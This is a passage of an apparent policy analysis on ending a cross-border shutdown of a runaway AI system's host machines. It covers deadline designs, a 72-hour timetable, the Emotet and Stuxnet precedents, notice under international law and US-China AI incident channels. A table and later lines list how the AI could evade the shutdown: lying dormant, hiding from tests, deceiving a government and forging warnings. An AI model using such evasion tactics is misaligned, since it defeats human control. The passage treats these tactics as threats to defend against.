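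A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent, medium on sovereignty and low on accuracy. A condition based on progress in preparedness, such as better safety research, scores high on accuracy, medium on verifiability and sovereignty, and low on precedent. State A faces a similar trade-off in choosing when to end the shutdown. Everyone can verify that a Friday deadline has passed, but that doesn't show that the AI system is gone. The condition "no trace of the system remains" describes the danger much better, but the two governments could argue for months about whether it had been met.

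Finke also considers how people might manipulate these rules. AI developers who expected a limit to lapse could prepare in the meantime to expand. If a limit lasted until AI incidents stopped, someone who wanted to keep it could cause incidents deliberately. People could manipulate a shutdown in similar ways.

| Rule for ending | What B can check | How a hostile A could abuse it | How the AI system could exploit it |
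|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Whether A left the access it declared | By doing its damage before the date | By lying dormant until the date |
| Cessation condition | Whatever evidence A shares or B finds | By planting signs of the system to prolong the operation | By hiding well enough to pass the test |
| Fixed date that only B can extend | Whether A left or B agreed to more time | By doing its damage before the date | By deceiving B into refusing more time |

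Finke recommends combining an end date with conditions. An agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. States could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. None of the treaties Finke surveyed contains specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely, so a shutdown with a precise condition for ending would have little precedent in treaties.

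One of those treaties also shows that renewal does not guarantee continued participation. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by five years shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out.

These recommendations apply only partly here. Finke considers multi-year agreements that states join willingly, and assumes that the members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. On that assumption, accuracy matters most, followed by sovereignty and then verifiability. State B has agreed to nothing and may doubt that the AI system is dangerous. It would probably care much more about being able to verify A's departure than about whether the deadline suited the danger.

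### A shutdown that lapses after 72 hours

Suppose A disconnects the rented machines and announces that its authority over them will lapse after 72 hours unless B extends it. The timetable might look like this:

| Hour | What State A does | What State B can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disconnects the machines and privately notifies B | Check which machines are offline |
| 6 | Publishes its aims, the list of machines, the cessation condition and the expiry time | Compare the list with the damage |
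| 24 | Hands over its evidence about the AI system | Begin its own examination |
| 48 | Says whether it needs more time, and why | Question A's technicians |
| 72 | Loses its access unless B has agreed to an extension | Take control of the machines, or allow another 24 hours |

On the end date, A's control should lapse, but the machines should stay off until B chooses to restore service, since restoring it automatically could restart a surviving copy of the AI system. This would still show that A was willing to give up control, without forcing B to restart machines it hadn't finished checking.

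Suppose there is a 20% chance that a working copy remains on the machines at hour 72. If one remains, A always finds it and asks for more time, and B refuses 30% of these requests. With automatic restoration, the chance that the copy restarts is 6%. If B has to switch on the machines itself, and does so after half of its refusals, the chance falls to 3%.

As with joint approval of each step, the governments would have to agree on what B's silence means. Treating silence as refusal is safer for B, and keeping the machines off after A leaves would limit the harm if the AI system blocked B's reply.

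B would also gain some bargaining power. For instance, it could refuse A more time until A made a trade concession, even if B's own technicians agreed that the system was still there. A would then have to make the concession, leave too early or break its promise. An honest state might therefore hesitate to offer the arrangement to a rival.

The deadline's length affects what B can infer from it. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 60% chance that A is hostile. Suppose also that 80% of safety-minded states and 45% of hostile ones would accept a 72-hour limit that only B could extend. Many of those hostile states could finish their work in three days. If A accepts the limit, B's estimate falls to about 46%. If the limit were 12 hours, perhaps only 15% of hostile states would accept it, and B's estimate would fall to 36%. But only 40% of safety-minded states might accept so short a limit,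 so B would receive this stronger signal less often.

B would also have to wait for the most useful evidence, which is whether A leaves. When its ministers decide in the first few hours whether to mobilize, they can read A's promise and inspect how the expiry works, but they won't have that evidence yet.

### Three operations with limits

Police have already built an end date into a large cross-border operation. In January 2021, police forces from several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to break into computers and install other malicious programs. German federal police used the servers to send infected computers a replacement file that cut Emotet off from the criminals and was set to remove it on 25 April 2021. Security researchers soon found the date in the code, though some first misread it as 25 March because the program counted January as month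 zero.

The removal began on schedule, about three months after the takeover. The delay gave the owners of infected computers time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed. Emotet shows that a built-in date can work across many countries, and that outsiders can find it in advance. The confusion over the month is a reason for A to state its deadline in plain words, with a time zone, rather than leave B's analysts to work it out from code.

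The Emotet takedown is weaker evidence that announcing an end date would reassure a suspicious host. The German police were removing a criminal tool, not cutting off a rival's data center, and their deadline was for the end of the malware rather than the end of an outage. The threat also returned after the deadline, when Emotet's operators rebuilt their network and new infections appeared in November 2021.

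Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program, was also written to shut itself down if the computer's clock showed a date later than 24 June 2012. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 and found the stop date by analyzing the code, but Iran's engineers had no way of knowing the date while they were trying to work out why their centrifuges were failing.

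A secret end date may limit damage, but it can't reassure someone who doesn't know it exists. Scher and colleagues describe Stuxnet as reportedly the joint work of the United States and Israel, but neither government had publicly accepted responsibility, so Iran had nobody to hold to the worm's end date. The cutoff was also easy to defeat, because a computer whose clock was wrong could have kept running the worm after the deadline. If A's access depended on a timer, A and B would need a clock that neither A nor the AI system could change.

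Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told reporters that the American mission was not about regime change. Later that day, President Trump asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change. An Iranian official trying to judge American aims had two incompatible accounts from the same government within hours.

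The stated limits held for a while. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, a ceasefire followed, and the United States carried out no further strikes in that round of fighting. The American statement may have helped, but Iran also had good reason to avoid a longer war with a stronger opponent, so the outcome doesn't show that Iran believed the statement.

A much larger war followed in 2026, in which Iran attacked the data centers in the Gulf. In November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) still listed ending the Iran war among the subjects Trump said leaders might discuss. Hegseth may still have been honest in 2025, since a government can carry out one limited operation and choose a bigger one the next year. But anyone who took the limits of the 2025 strikes as a promise about later American conduct was mistaken.

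State B would have the same doubt about A. A statement that covers only this shutdown leaves open what A might do next month with what it has learned about the site. A could extend the promise to later conduct, for example by committing never to use the information in a military attack. B could not check such a commitment for years, and would probably give it little weight if A had recently exceeded the announced limits of another operation.

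### Notice to the host

International law sets some rules for what A must tell B, at least if A presents the shutdown as a countermeasure. Under Article 52 of the articles on state responsibility, A must first call on B to meet its obligations, notify B of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases, A may take the countermeasures needed to preserve its rights without that notice or offer.

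As worded, the urgent exception doesn't remove the duty to call on B to comply. A could send B a short demand to stop the attacks on A's hospitals, without naming the machines or revealing that a shutdown was ready. This would limit what the AI system could learn if it intercepted the message. Some states want more freedom than the articles allow. Britain, for example, has said it doesn't accept that states must always give prior notice of cyber countermeasures.

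Article 53 requires A to end its countermeasures as soon as B has complied with its obligations. This condition depends on B's conduct rather than on whether the AI system still exists. B might do everything the law requires while a copy survives. If the system were gone but B still owed compensation for an earlier breach, Article 53 alone might let A continue. A should therefore publish a narrower condition and promise to leave once the system is gone, even if the two governments still have other disputes.

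Articles 52 and 53 don't apply if A relies on necessity instead. But necessity excuses a breach only while the peril lasts, so A would still have to stop when it ended. Publishing the condition would help B hold A to that limit.

None of these rules guarantees that a message reaches the right people before B responds. A bilateral communication channel is a possible solution, and the United States and China announced plans for one in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to set it up. The White House said it was for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents".

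Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He thought both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

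EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a proposed channel that would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models. State A could use such a channel to report a runaway system without mentioning that it was about to disconnect the other country's computers. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considered a case in which AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country. He found it unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". State A would find that assurance even harder to give if it had deliberately caused the outage.

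As of late November 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the channel was working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for it on 10 November but gave no start date. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what these would be or when they would be negotiated.

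In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and he presented this as a major achievement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If A's promise to leave B's data center existed only as one minister's account of a conversation, B would have no agreed text to hold A to.

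A working channel would need a standard message giving the location, the machines affected, the start and expiry times, and the name of an official who could answer questions. Each government would also need a way to confirm that the other had sent the message, since a capable AI system might forge a warning to provoke a shutdown or an assurance to delay one. The channel would connect only Washington and Beijing, so if State B were any other country, State A would have to reach it through embassies, military hotlines or cybersecurity agencies, whose staff might never have seen such a message.
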